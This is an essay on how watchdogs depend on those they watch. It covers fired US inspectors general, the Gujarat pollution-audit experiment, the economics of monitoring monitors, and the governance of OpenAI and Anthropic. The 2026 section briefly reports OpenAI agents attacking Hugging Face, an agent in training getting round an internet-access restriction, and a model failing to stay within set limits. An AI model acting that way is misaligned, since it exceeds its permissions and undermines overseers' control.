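On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House fired inspectors general in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, 17 lost their jobs, including those at all but two of the cabinet departments. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the agencies then cut off the inspectors general's access to buildings, computers and networks. Eight of the inspectors general sued on 12 February, arguing that the president had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice or proper reasons.

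Ronald Reagan had also dismissed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, before the notice rule existed, and later reappointed some of them. In 2025 the government argued that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after telling Congress, according to the summary in Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, went further in a brief supporting Eric Soskin, a former inspector general who took the president's side. It argued that the president may remove such officials at will, and that reinstating them would make the executive branch less accountable.

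Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, which she called "obvious", as Spector reported for Reuters. She refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general because an injunction required them to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not make good later. Even if she reinstated them, the president could notify Congress and lawfully dismiss them 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that being unable to work for those 30 days was not irreparable harm.

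In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, Greenblatt (2025), who had been inspector general at the Interior Department and chaired the inspectors' council, welcomed the finding of illegality and said it confirmed what many inspectors had long maintained. But the finding had little practical effect on the president. The law had given the inspectors only a month's protection, and the judge could not restore more than that. She postponed deciding whether the eight were entitled to anything else, such as the back pay they had asked for, until the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the president's power to dismiss officials. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists their case as ongoing.

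Congress, which the notice rule was meant to benefit, did little more. Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the committee's senior Democrat wrote to ask for the missing reasons, and 29 Democratic senators supported the lawsuit. Meanwhile, the Senate's Republican majority moved ahead with replacements. The nominee for Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been an adviser to the department's secretary, and the nominee for Labor, Anthony D'Esposito, was a former Republican congressman. Their backgrounds do not prove capture, since people can behave independently in a new post. But the Senate's response fits the weakness in Madison's remedy, that one branch has little motive to resist another when the same party controls both.

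### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The case Reyes was waiting for concerned a different kind of overseer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices companies. It makes binding rules, investigates businesses, and has collected billions of dollars in penalties. Five commissioners lead it for seven-year terms, and the law let a president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. They were among the members of at least eight independent agencies who sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

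On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the protection was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to use it and can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had made an exception for the FTC because its work was supposedly more like that of a court or a legislature. The majority said that the FTC's enforcement of some 80 statutes is plainly executive work, and overruled whatever was left of the exception.

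The majority's argument was partly about who checks the officials who check others. The majority quoted Madison, who told the first Congress in 1789 that officials of every rank should depend on the president, and the president on the community. This makes voters the final check. But voters who dislike what an independent commissioner does cannot remove him or anyone who can. The majority also doubted that such officials were really independent, and thought they often became more subservient to Congress instead.

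The argument is stronger for the FTC than for an inspector general. The FTC watches companies, so the president who supervises it is a third party, at least in principle. An inspector general watches the president's own departments and therefore depends on the party being overseen. Voters could punish a president for dismissing honest inspectors only if they learned what the inspectors had been about to find. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling left the president with "far greater power than ever before". FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* reports that Slaughter said the ruling would let presidents replace watchdogs with lapdogs.

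The ruling means that a fixed term no longer protects anyone from dismissal at independent agencies that do similar work to the FTC's. The court left some cases open, including the Federal Reserve (the central bank), courts that Congress has set up outside the ordinary judiciary, and offices with no executive power. In a separate decision the same day, the justices voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she fought her dismissal. According to Ballotpedia, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the opposite result would have turned her protection into "little more than at-will employment". Cook kept her job during the lawsuit, unlike the inspectors general, largely because the law gave her a long term that only a good reason could end, whereas it required a month's notice for them.

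Inspectors general never had for-cause protection, and the ruling probably prevents Congress from giving it to them. The notice rule may also be in doubt, since the majority said that neither Congress nor the courts may force a president to keep people "with whom he cannot work". A defender of the rule could answer that a month's delay does not force him to keep anyone. Gillian Metzger, a legal scholar quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called the language on removing subordinates extraordinarily broad and noted that it made no exception for ordinary civil servants. If later courts read it that way, it could also apply to the auditors and investigators who work for the inspectors general.

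Congress could instead put a watchdog outside the executive branch, as it has with the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. However, an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Bowsher v. Synar*, held that this official may not execute the laws, because Congress can remove him. American law therefore now seldom allows an oversight body both binding powers and protection from dismissal by the president.

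### The Integrity Committee

Inspectors general also need oversight. Since 2008, the law has required the Integrity Committee of their own council to handle complaints against them and their senior staff. The committee consists mostly of inspectors general, with one official from the FBI and one from the government's ethics office. It can ask another inspector general's office to investigate, and it sends its findings to Congress and to either the president or the agency head who made the appointment. It can recommend discipline but cannot impose it, so it has roughly the same powers over inspectors general as they have over their agencies.

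This is sometimes enough. Laura Wertheimer, the inspector general of the agency that regulates housing finance, resigned in 2021 after the committee reported that she had abused her authority and obstructed its inquiry. In October 2024, after a years-long investigation, the committee found misconduct by Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for Homeland Security. One finding concerned a $1.4 million contract for outside lawyers to investigate former colleagues. Cuffari denied wrongdoing. The committee told President Biden that removal was among the penalties he could consider, but Biden did not remove him. Three months later, Trump dismissed nearly all the cabinet departments' inspectors general but kept two, including Cuffari.

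Critics complain that the committee is slow and secretive, dismisses most complaints without an investigation, and has members judging their colleagues. Spinoza had the same worry about patricians who might one day need leniency themselves. An outside judge would reduce the problem, but a president who chose that judge would gain another way to pressure inspectors who annoyed him. The present arrangement does not fully prevent such pressure either. The White House budget office withheld the council's funding at the start of October 2025 and released part of it the following month, after Republican senators objected.

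The greater difficulty is that oversight of inspectors general ends with the president, as does the oversight they carry out. The committee's findings are advisory, so a president can keep an inspector general it has found unfit or dismiss one about whom it has heard no complaint.

### Strong powers, weak powers and the same dependence

| | CICIG | US inspectors general |
|---|---|---|
| Could do alone | Investigate, publish, file complaints | Investigate, report, subpoena documents |
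| Needed others to | Charge, arrest and convict | Prosecute, or change anything |
| Appointed by | UN Secretary-General | The president with the Senate, or an agency head |
| Paid by | Foreign donors | Congress |
| Who could end its work | Guatemala's government, every two years | The president, at any time |
| Checked by | Local courts, the Secretary-General, donors | The Integrity Committee, Congress, the president |
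| When the government defied it | The court ruled for it, but it closed in 2019 | The court found a violation, but did not reinstate them |

CICIG's power to join prosecutions turned its findings into arrests, and in 2015 the first arrests made it harder for Pérez Molina to let the commission lapse. But the same power gave Morales a strong reason to destroy it, and he first moved against it two days after it asked for his immunity to be lifted. The American case suggests that a watchdog without sanctions is not necessarily safer, since Trump dismissed the inspectors general before they had reported on anything his new administration had done. Their offices survived with deputies in charge, whereas Guatemala lost its commission altogether.

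Two cases cannot separate the effect of a body's powers from the effect of its protection against dismissal. Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, studied a much larger group, the national human rights institutions that now exist in almost 120 countries. Many of these are ombudsmen who can recommend but not compel. The study combined statistics with case studies and accounted for differences such as national wealth, armed conflict and level of democracy. It found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to these institutions' effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments. This is evidence that written rules can make a difference even where rulers do not respect the law.

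Linos and Pegram single out the right to handle complaints from the public as particularly useful, though it is neither a sanction nor a protection against dismissal. They attribute its value to the broad support it helps an institution build, presumably because people the institution has helped have a reason to defend it. Inspectors general take complaints too, but mostly about waste and fraud inside agencies, and few Americans would notice if their inspectors general were gone. Some of the apparent effect of a watchdog's rules may come from the government's intentions, since governments that intend to tolerate a watchdog may also write it better rules.

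One of their case studies, Peru, comes closer to separating the two things. President Alberto Fujimori had shut down Congress in 1992 and ruled with few restraints. The ombudsman's office, which opened in 1996, could investigate, recommend, report and bring cases to court, including challenges to laws, but it could not order officials to do anything. Under the constitution, Congress could remove the ombudsman only by a two-thirds vote, or 80 of 120 members, and Fujimori's party had won 67 seats. The ombudsman, Jorge Santistevan, helped to free several hundred people wrongly imprisoned for terrorism, criticised the conduct of the 2000 election, and outlasted Fujimori in office. Peru's constitutional judges had far more power, since they could strike down laws. When some of them ruled in 1997 that Fujimori could not stand for a third term, his majority in Congress dismissed three of them.

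Security of tenure was probably not the only reason for the difference. The judges had threatened Fujimori's hold on office, while the ombudsman mostly asked him to correct injustices, which he could do with little harm to himself. Fujimori might have won the 13 missing votes if Santistevan had endangered him as directly. But he would have needed those votes from his opponents, whereas Morales only had to withhold a letter.

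Human rights institutions are also checked by a body that their own governments do not control. A worldwide association of these institutions reviews and grades its members, and only those with an "A" may speak in the UN Human Rights Council. It has downgraded the institutions of Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela. Like the Integrity Committee, it relies on peers, and critics protested when Qatar's institution kept its "A" despite its closeness to the government. But the association can impose a small sanction without asking the president of the country concerned.

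## The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers clearer evidence than the Guatemalan and American cases about what happens when watchdogs depend less on those they watch. The experiment ended some factories' control over the private auditors who measured their pollution and had a second team recheck the auditors' work, but it gave the auditors no new power over the factories. The auditors became much more honest, and the worst polluters appear to have cut their emissions.

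### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the experiment.) The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have an outsider audit them every year. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them properly.

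Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificate for filing false reports, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

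But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor and pay only for a report it liked. Prices suggest that many did. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, yet plants paid 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors both said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300). At those prices, some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

The board did not trust the reports enough to base strong penalties on them, according to Greenstone (2013). Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, but the court refused.

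### What the experiment changed

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the board itself. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to have a private audit. They assigned 233 plants at random to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept him.
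- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

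The first two parts gave auditors a kind of security of tenure and budget, at least for the year, because a plant could not dismiss its auditor or change the auditor's pay. The other two parts were oversight of the auditors themselves. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured some plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under each system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed actual pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no report.

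### Why readings just below the limit gave the auditors away

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7% exceeded it. When the colleges remeasured the same chimneys, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

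The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' measurements did not. This difference is stronger evidence of fraud than the cluster alone, because two innocent explanations for the cluster would make the true readings cluster there too. Owners might clean up just enough to pass, since cleaning costs money, or a regulator friendly to industry might have set the limit where most plants already were.

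The plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so an honest audit might show less pollution than a surprise visit, which could account for part of the gap. This is unlikely to explain why so many plants had readings just under the limit, because emissions vary too much for an owner to control them that precisely. It also does not explain why the reform narrowed the gap, since plants in both groups knew the dates.

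The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. An auditor who wanted to please the owner would have had no reason to make a clean chimney look dirtier, so it seems that some auditors skipped the measurement and wrote down a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

The table gives the main results across all the pollutants studied. Its last column shows 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Duflo and colleagues published. Pollution levels are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings varied.

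| Outcome | Under the old system | Effect of the reform | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | −23 points | −31 to −16 |
| Extra readings reported just below the limit | 27% | −19 points | −25 to −12 |
| Actual pollution, air and water | | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Actual water pollution | | −0.30 | −0.61 to +0.01 |
| Actual air pollution | | −0.05 | −0.16 to +0.06 |
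| Readings truly within the limit | 57% | +3 points | −3 to +8 |

The reform's effect on auditors' honesty is large and well established. False reports of compliance fell by about four-fifths, though some auditors continued to invent figures. For particulates, 39% of the reformed group's audit readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants it had been assigned to than at the plants that had hired it. The reform therefore changed how existing firms behaved, rather than merely attracting more honest ones.

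The effect on pollution is less certain. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11, which is barely distinguishable from zero. They had reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' long records of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%, but the confidence interval is wide, so that figure is less precise than it looks.

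The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But everyone in the reformed group got the bonus at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

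### Hurwicz's answer to Juvenal

The colleges checked the auditors, but nobody in the experiment had the job of rechecking the colleges. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He won the prize for his work on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules that still work when people pursue their own interests. Rules describe only the legal moves, but people play what Hurwicz calls the true game, which includes the illegal ones. An auditor may be supposed to choose between ways of measuring smoke, for example, but he can also invent the number. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves leave people worse off than legal ones. That usually requires an enforcer, who can also make illegal moves and so needs an enforcer in turn.

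Hurwicz thought the chain of guardians could end in several ways. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he called intervenors, are honest by conviction and have enough power or standing to discipline those below them. Voters can act as the last guardians if they can throw out officials who tolerate corruption. Ambition may also be enough. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials advanced their own careers by setting up a sting that led to arrests.

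He also imagined a circle of only three guards, in which the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Hurwicz assumes that watching a guard is enough to make him honest. If it is not, the guards can trade leniency. The first guard can offer to overlook the third's failings if the third overlooks those of the second, who then has a reason to be lenient with the first. Spinoza's judges and syndics, who could punish each other, could have made a similar trade.

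### Testing a monitor with a planted violation

Some monitors are dishonest, but even an honest one may not bother to check. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the till herself and pays Bob to make sure each night that the money in it matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the count and report that all is well, and if she pays extra for each mismatch he reports, he can skip it and report one every night.

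In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot know which report will get him paid unless he counts. In the published version of the paper, Rahman (2012) describes this as a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring.

A second example shows what such a contract costs. Robinson watches a worker called Friday, which takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay. The owner secretly tells Friday to work nine days out of ten and to idle on the tenth. Robinson earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting idleness. He earns nothing for a wrong report.

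If Robinson watches, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, less 1 for his effort, which leaves 1. If he never watches and always says that Friday worked, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 = 1. Always saying that Friday idled also earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. He is indifferent between the three, so a slightly higher reward makes watching worthwhile. If the owner plants a violation only one day in a hundred, the tests disrupt the work less, but the reward for spotting a violation must rise to about 100.

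Rahman also has an answer to the regress. If a monitor cuts a corner in a way that no test could reveal, his reports are by definition no different from those of a monitor who did the whole job, so they still expose a worker who shirks. The owner only has to deter the shortcuts that would let shirking go unnoticed, and can catch those by planting violations.

Rahman acknowledges that this works less well if the people involved talk to each other. Friday could tell Robinson about his secret instructions, and then neither would need to make an effort. Rahman also assumes that the owner can prove afterwards what the instructions were. Without proof, Ann could avoid paying Bob by lying about whether she had taken the money.

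Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of bombs onto their screens, and police forces test officers by leaving a wallet full of marked money near them. They plant these violations because real ones are rare. In Gujarat the colleges did not need to plant any, because more than 40% of true readings under the old system were over the limit. Real pollution was therefore likely to expose an auditor who had not measured.

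### How often to re-inspect

Suppose a plant offers its auditor a bribe *b* for a false report. The auditor gets a fee *f* either way, but if a second team exposes the lie, he loses the fee and also suffers a penalty *p*, such as a fine or lost future work. If *q* is the chance of re-inspection, lying gains him *b* for certain and costs him *f* + *p* with probability *q*. Honest reporting therefore pays when

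*q* > *b* / (*f* + *p*).

If the fee is 45,000 rupees, as in the experiment, and we assume a bribe of 20,000 and a penalty of 55,000, the threshold is 20,000/(45,000 + 55,000). An auditor can therefore expect to earn more by being honest when the chance of re-inspection is above 20%. The table shows how quickly this threshold changes.

| Change to the example | Chance of re-inspection needed |
|---|---|
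| None | 20% |
| The re-inspector catches only half of all false reports | 40% |
| The auditor loses his fee but faces no other penalty | 44% |
| The auditor also skips the measurements, saving 26,000 rupees | 46% |
| The plant raises its bribe to 120,000 rupees | No rate is enough |

The 26,000 rupees is Duflo and colleagues' estimate of what an auditor who really did the work would spend on travel, sampling and laboratory tests. The last row is the most worrying because a plant that expects a true report to close it down could pay an auditor far more than the auditor stands to lose. Harsher penalties for plants can therefore make their auditors harder to keep honest.

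The experiment's recheck rate was 20%, but an auditor who lied routinely ran a much higher risk of having a false report rechecked. If he had 15 plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. The accuracy bonus also applied to his pay for every audit in the reformed group, so an auditor in the bottom quarter for accuracy earned 17,500 rupees less per plant than one in the top half. That loss would outweigh small bribes at every plant, but not large ones. The threat of losing his certificate, which the experiment left vague, may have deterred him from taking those.

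### Bribing the re-inspector

The calculation assumes that the re-inspector is honest. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, asks what happens when the re-inspector can be bribed too. An auditor who would lose 100,000 rupees if exposed will pay up to that much for silence, so the re-inspector needs a reward of at least 100,000 rupees for exposing the auditor.

But a reward that large tempts the re-inspector to accuse honest auditors without checking their work, so a third person must be able to punish false accusations. If that person punishes 80% of them, the penalty must be at least 125,000 rupees to make them unprofitable. The re-inspector would then pay the third person up to 125,000 rupees to keep quiet, so the third person needs a reward that matches the bribe. With these numbers, the sums grow by at least a quarter at each level and pass 900,000 rupees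 after ten levels.

Strulovici proves a general version of this. He assumes that monitors care only about money, that investigations sometimes miss the truth, and that each monitor can strike a deal with the next. Truthful monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. He takes this to show how much enforcement depends on ethical behaviour, which in Hurwicz's terms means that the chain of monitors needs an intervenor somewhere.

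The experiment put the engineering colleges in that position. They were unlikely to want favours from these plants, because they were certified to audit a more polluting class of plant and would never audit this one. Two years also gave them little time to start colluding with the auditors, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken if rechecking went on for longer and such collusion began. So the experiment is good evidence that one honest layer of oversight can keep the layer below it honest, but it did not test how long the upper layer would stay honest.

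### The regulator behind the auditors

Before and after the reform, auditors could only measure and report. The board could fine a plant or shut off its power, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of the plants. It kept its harshest measures for the worst offenders. Readings of up to one and a half times the limit led to a closure warning or a disconnection in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings of more than ten times the limit.

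The plants seem to have responded to this pattern, in which a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The estimated effect of the reform was close to zero for most plants and larger only among the dirtiest fifth, though these estimates are all statistically uncertain. This explains how average pollution could fall while the number of readings within the limit hardly changed.

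The auditors thus relied on outside backing. Every plant in the experiment was subject to a regulator, so the results cannot show what honest reports would have achieved alone. The board's threats also had limits. Each year around 30% of the plants in the sample filed no audit, for reasons ranging from closure to deliberately risking the penalty, and the reform did not noticeably change this.

Other work with the same regulator suggests that better information helps most when it reaches someone who will act on it. Alongside the audit reform, the researchers had the board double its inspections of some plants and choose the extra visits at random. They reported in 2018 that compliance rose only slightly, probably because inspectors who used their own judgement were better at finding extreme polluters. Choosing plants at random makes no use of what inspectors know, whereas assigning auditors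 at random is sensible because it stops a plant from picking a friend.

In neighbouring Maharashtra, regulators began publishing ratings of large plants in 2017, giving each one to five stars based on its emissions. Early results reported by J-PAL suggest that publicly rated plants were more likely to receive a formal legal notice from the regulator. In Surat, a market in pollution permits used sensors instead of visiting auditors, and participating plants emitted 20 to 30% less than plants under the ordinary rules. Like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, the sensors need no guard to operate them, but someone still has to stop plant owners from tampering with them.

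### What became of the reform

The board approved the new system in 2012, but the High Court had ordered the old one and had to permit the change, so the new system began only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee.

The rechecking did not last. The board had agreed that academic experts would remeasure a sample of the auditors' readings, but 3ie found in 2019 that this had still not begun and that officials were only reading through the reports. A former official said that the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the others for later. 3ie suspects that the cause was a shortage of money and staff, and perhaps the influence of the existing auditors, whose work would have been checked.

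This matters because the parts of the reform support one another. A plant can no longer hire a lenient auditor, but it can still bribe the one the software assigns, and without on-site rechecks the *q* in the calculation is close to zero. Officials could check from their desks for auditors whose readings cluster suspiciously below the limit, but an auditor who knew this could invent more varied numbers. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives a measure of the audits' accuracy since 2015.

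Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but did not adopt them, and as of 2019 their plants still certified their own compliance once a year. The national government issued Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025 (Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). The rules provide for random assignment (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*), and a government-appointed agency will certify auditors and monitor their work (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But the government will settle the fees, the payment process and the method of random assignment in later guidelines, according to a summary in the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin*, and those guidelines will determine whether a plant can still influence what its auditor earns.

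## Oversight bodies created by technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Gujarat's factories chose their own auditors under rules written by the state, whereas three technology companies have written the rules for their own overseers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put a nonprofit board in charge of its business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a trust the right to choose most of its directors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board that can overrule its decisions about individual posts. No law required these arrangements, so each case also tests how far a company can bind itself.

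### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them limited profits, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board's duty was to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to the investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority could dismiss anyone, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither Altman nor Microsoft could lawfully take that power away, so on paper the board had an independent power of resistance.

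On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. They dismissed Altman in a video call and told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The directors also removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he resigned within hours.

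By Saturday, investors were pressing the board to reinstate Altman. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and staff would lose the proceeds if the company collapsed. Executives demanded reasons for the firing, but the directors gave few. When someone warned that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Her answer was a defensible reading of her legal duty but was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs were at stake.

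On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.

On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all the employees. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal, which left three directors still defending the decision.

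Late on Tuesday the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

Nobody had legally overruled the board, but the company's value lay mostly in its staff, who could resign. Microsoft could hire them, and the investors could withhold their money. Each of these threats made the others more credible. Without Microsoft's offer, for example, 700 people would have been threatening to leave good jobs with no other job lined up.

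OpenAI's directors made things worse by refusing to tell employees why they had dismissed Altman, a popular chief executive. Fichte's ephors had to bring charges in public, because people asked to take sides against their government need to know what it did. A fuller account from the directors might have won over some of the staff, although many would still have had money at stake. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also faulted them for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or any warning to the people most affected. Altman rejoined the board that month.

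### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI later proposed that the nonprofit give up all control of the business. The proposal needed the attention of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both had played little visible part in November 2023. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court to enforce that. After talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025.

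The two attorneys general let a different plan proceed that October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

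This arrangement protects the foundation better than the old one in one respect, because the company must notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance. But at the time of the agreement, all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board, so the power to remove company directors was largely held by those same directors.

The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, and Altman led it at first, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. That September, according to Jay Peters of The Verge, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay model launches. Altman left, and the members were then Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

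The agreement with the attorneys general strengthened the committee, which now belongs to the foundation. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of the board. The committee's four members can halt the release of a model they consider unsafe, according to an Associated Press interview with Kolter carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. This power is a veto on the scale set out earlier, but Kolter would not tell the interviewer whether the committee had ever used it.

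We don't know how well the veto would hold up in a dispute. If the committee blocked a profitable release, the same employees and investors could press for the removal of its members, most of whom are also the company's directors. But the attorneys general could now ask a court to enforce the agreement, which gives the committee stronger outside support than the directors had in 2023, as long as both officials remain willing to act. One commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure hindered a stock market listing. OpenAI would then have to persuade two elected officials, which is possible but harder than persuading a board.

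### Who paused OpenAI's work in 2026?

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could break into well-protected systems without much human guidance. The company would expand its safety tests and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, a month after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

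OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Later that month the company paused training of its most capable models, after an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests.

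It is unclear who inside OpenAI made these decisions or whether Kolter's committee took part. The committee does not publish its decisions, as Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* points out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that defines the "critical" level, offers some indication. Its April 2025 version leaves the final decision on a release to executives, with advice from an internal safety group. The committee can ask for information and review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

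If that division of labour still applied in 2026, the executives probably ordered the pauses, and so could also have ended them, while the committee at most pressed for them or approved them. The pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes accept the disadvantages of waiting. But they came after public embarrassments and while governments were taking an interest, so they are weak evidence that a committee could force the company to wait.

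### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company describes it as an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. Its power comes from special shares, called Class T, that let it elect some of the directors and remove them. Anthropic phased in this right, and the trust's appointees first made up a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics.

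The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss him. This would be slower than in 2023, when OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive directly, and staff and investors would have time to organise against it. But the trustees would also have time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors did not allow for.

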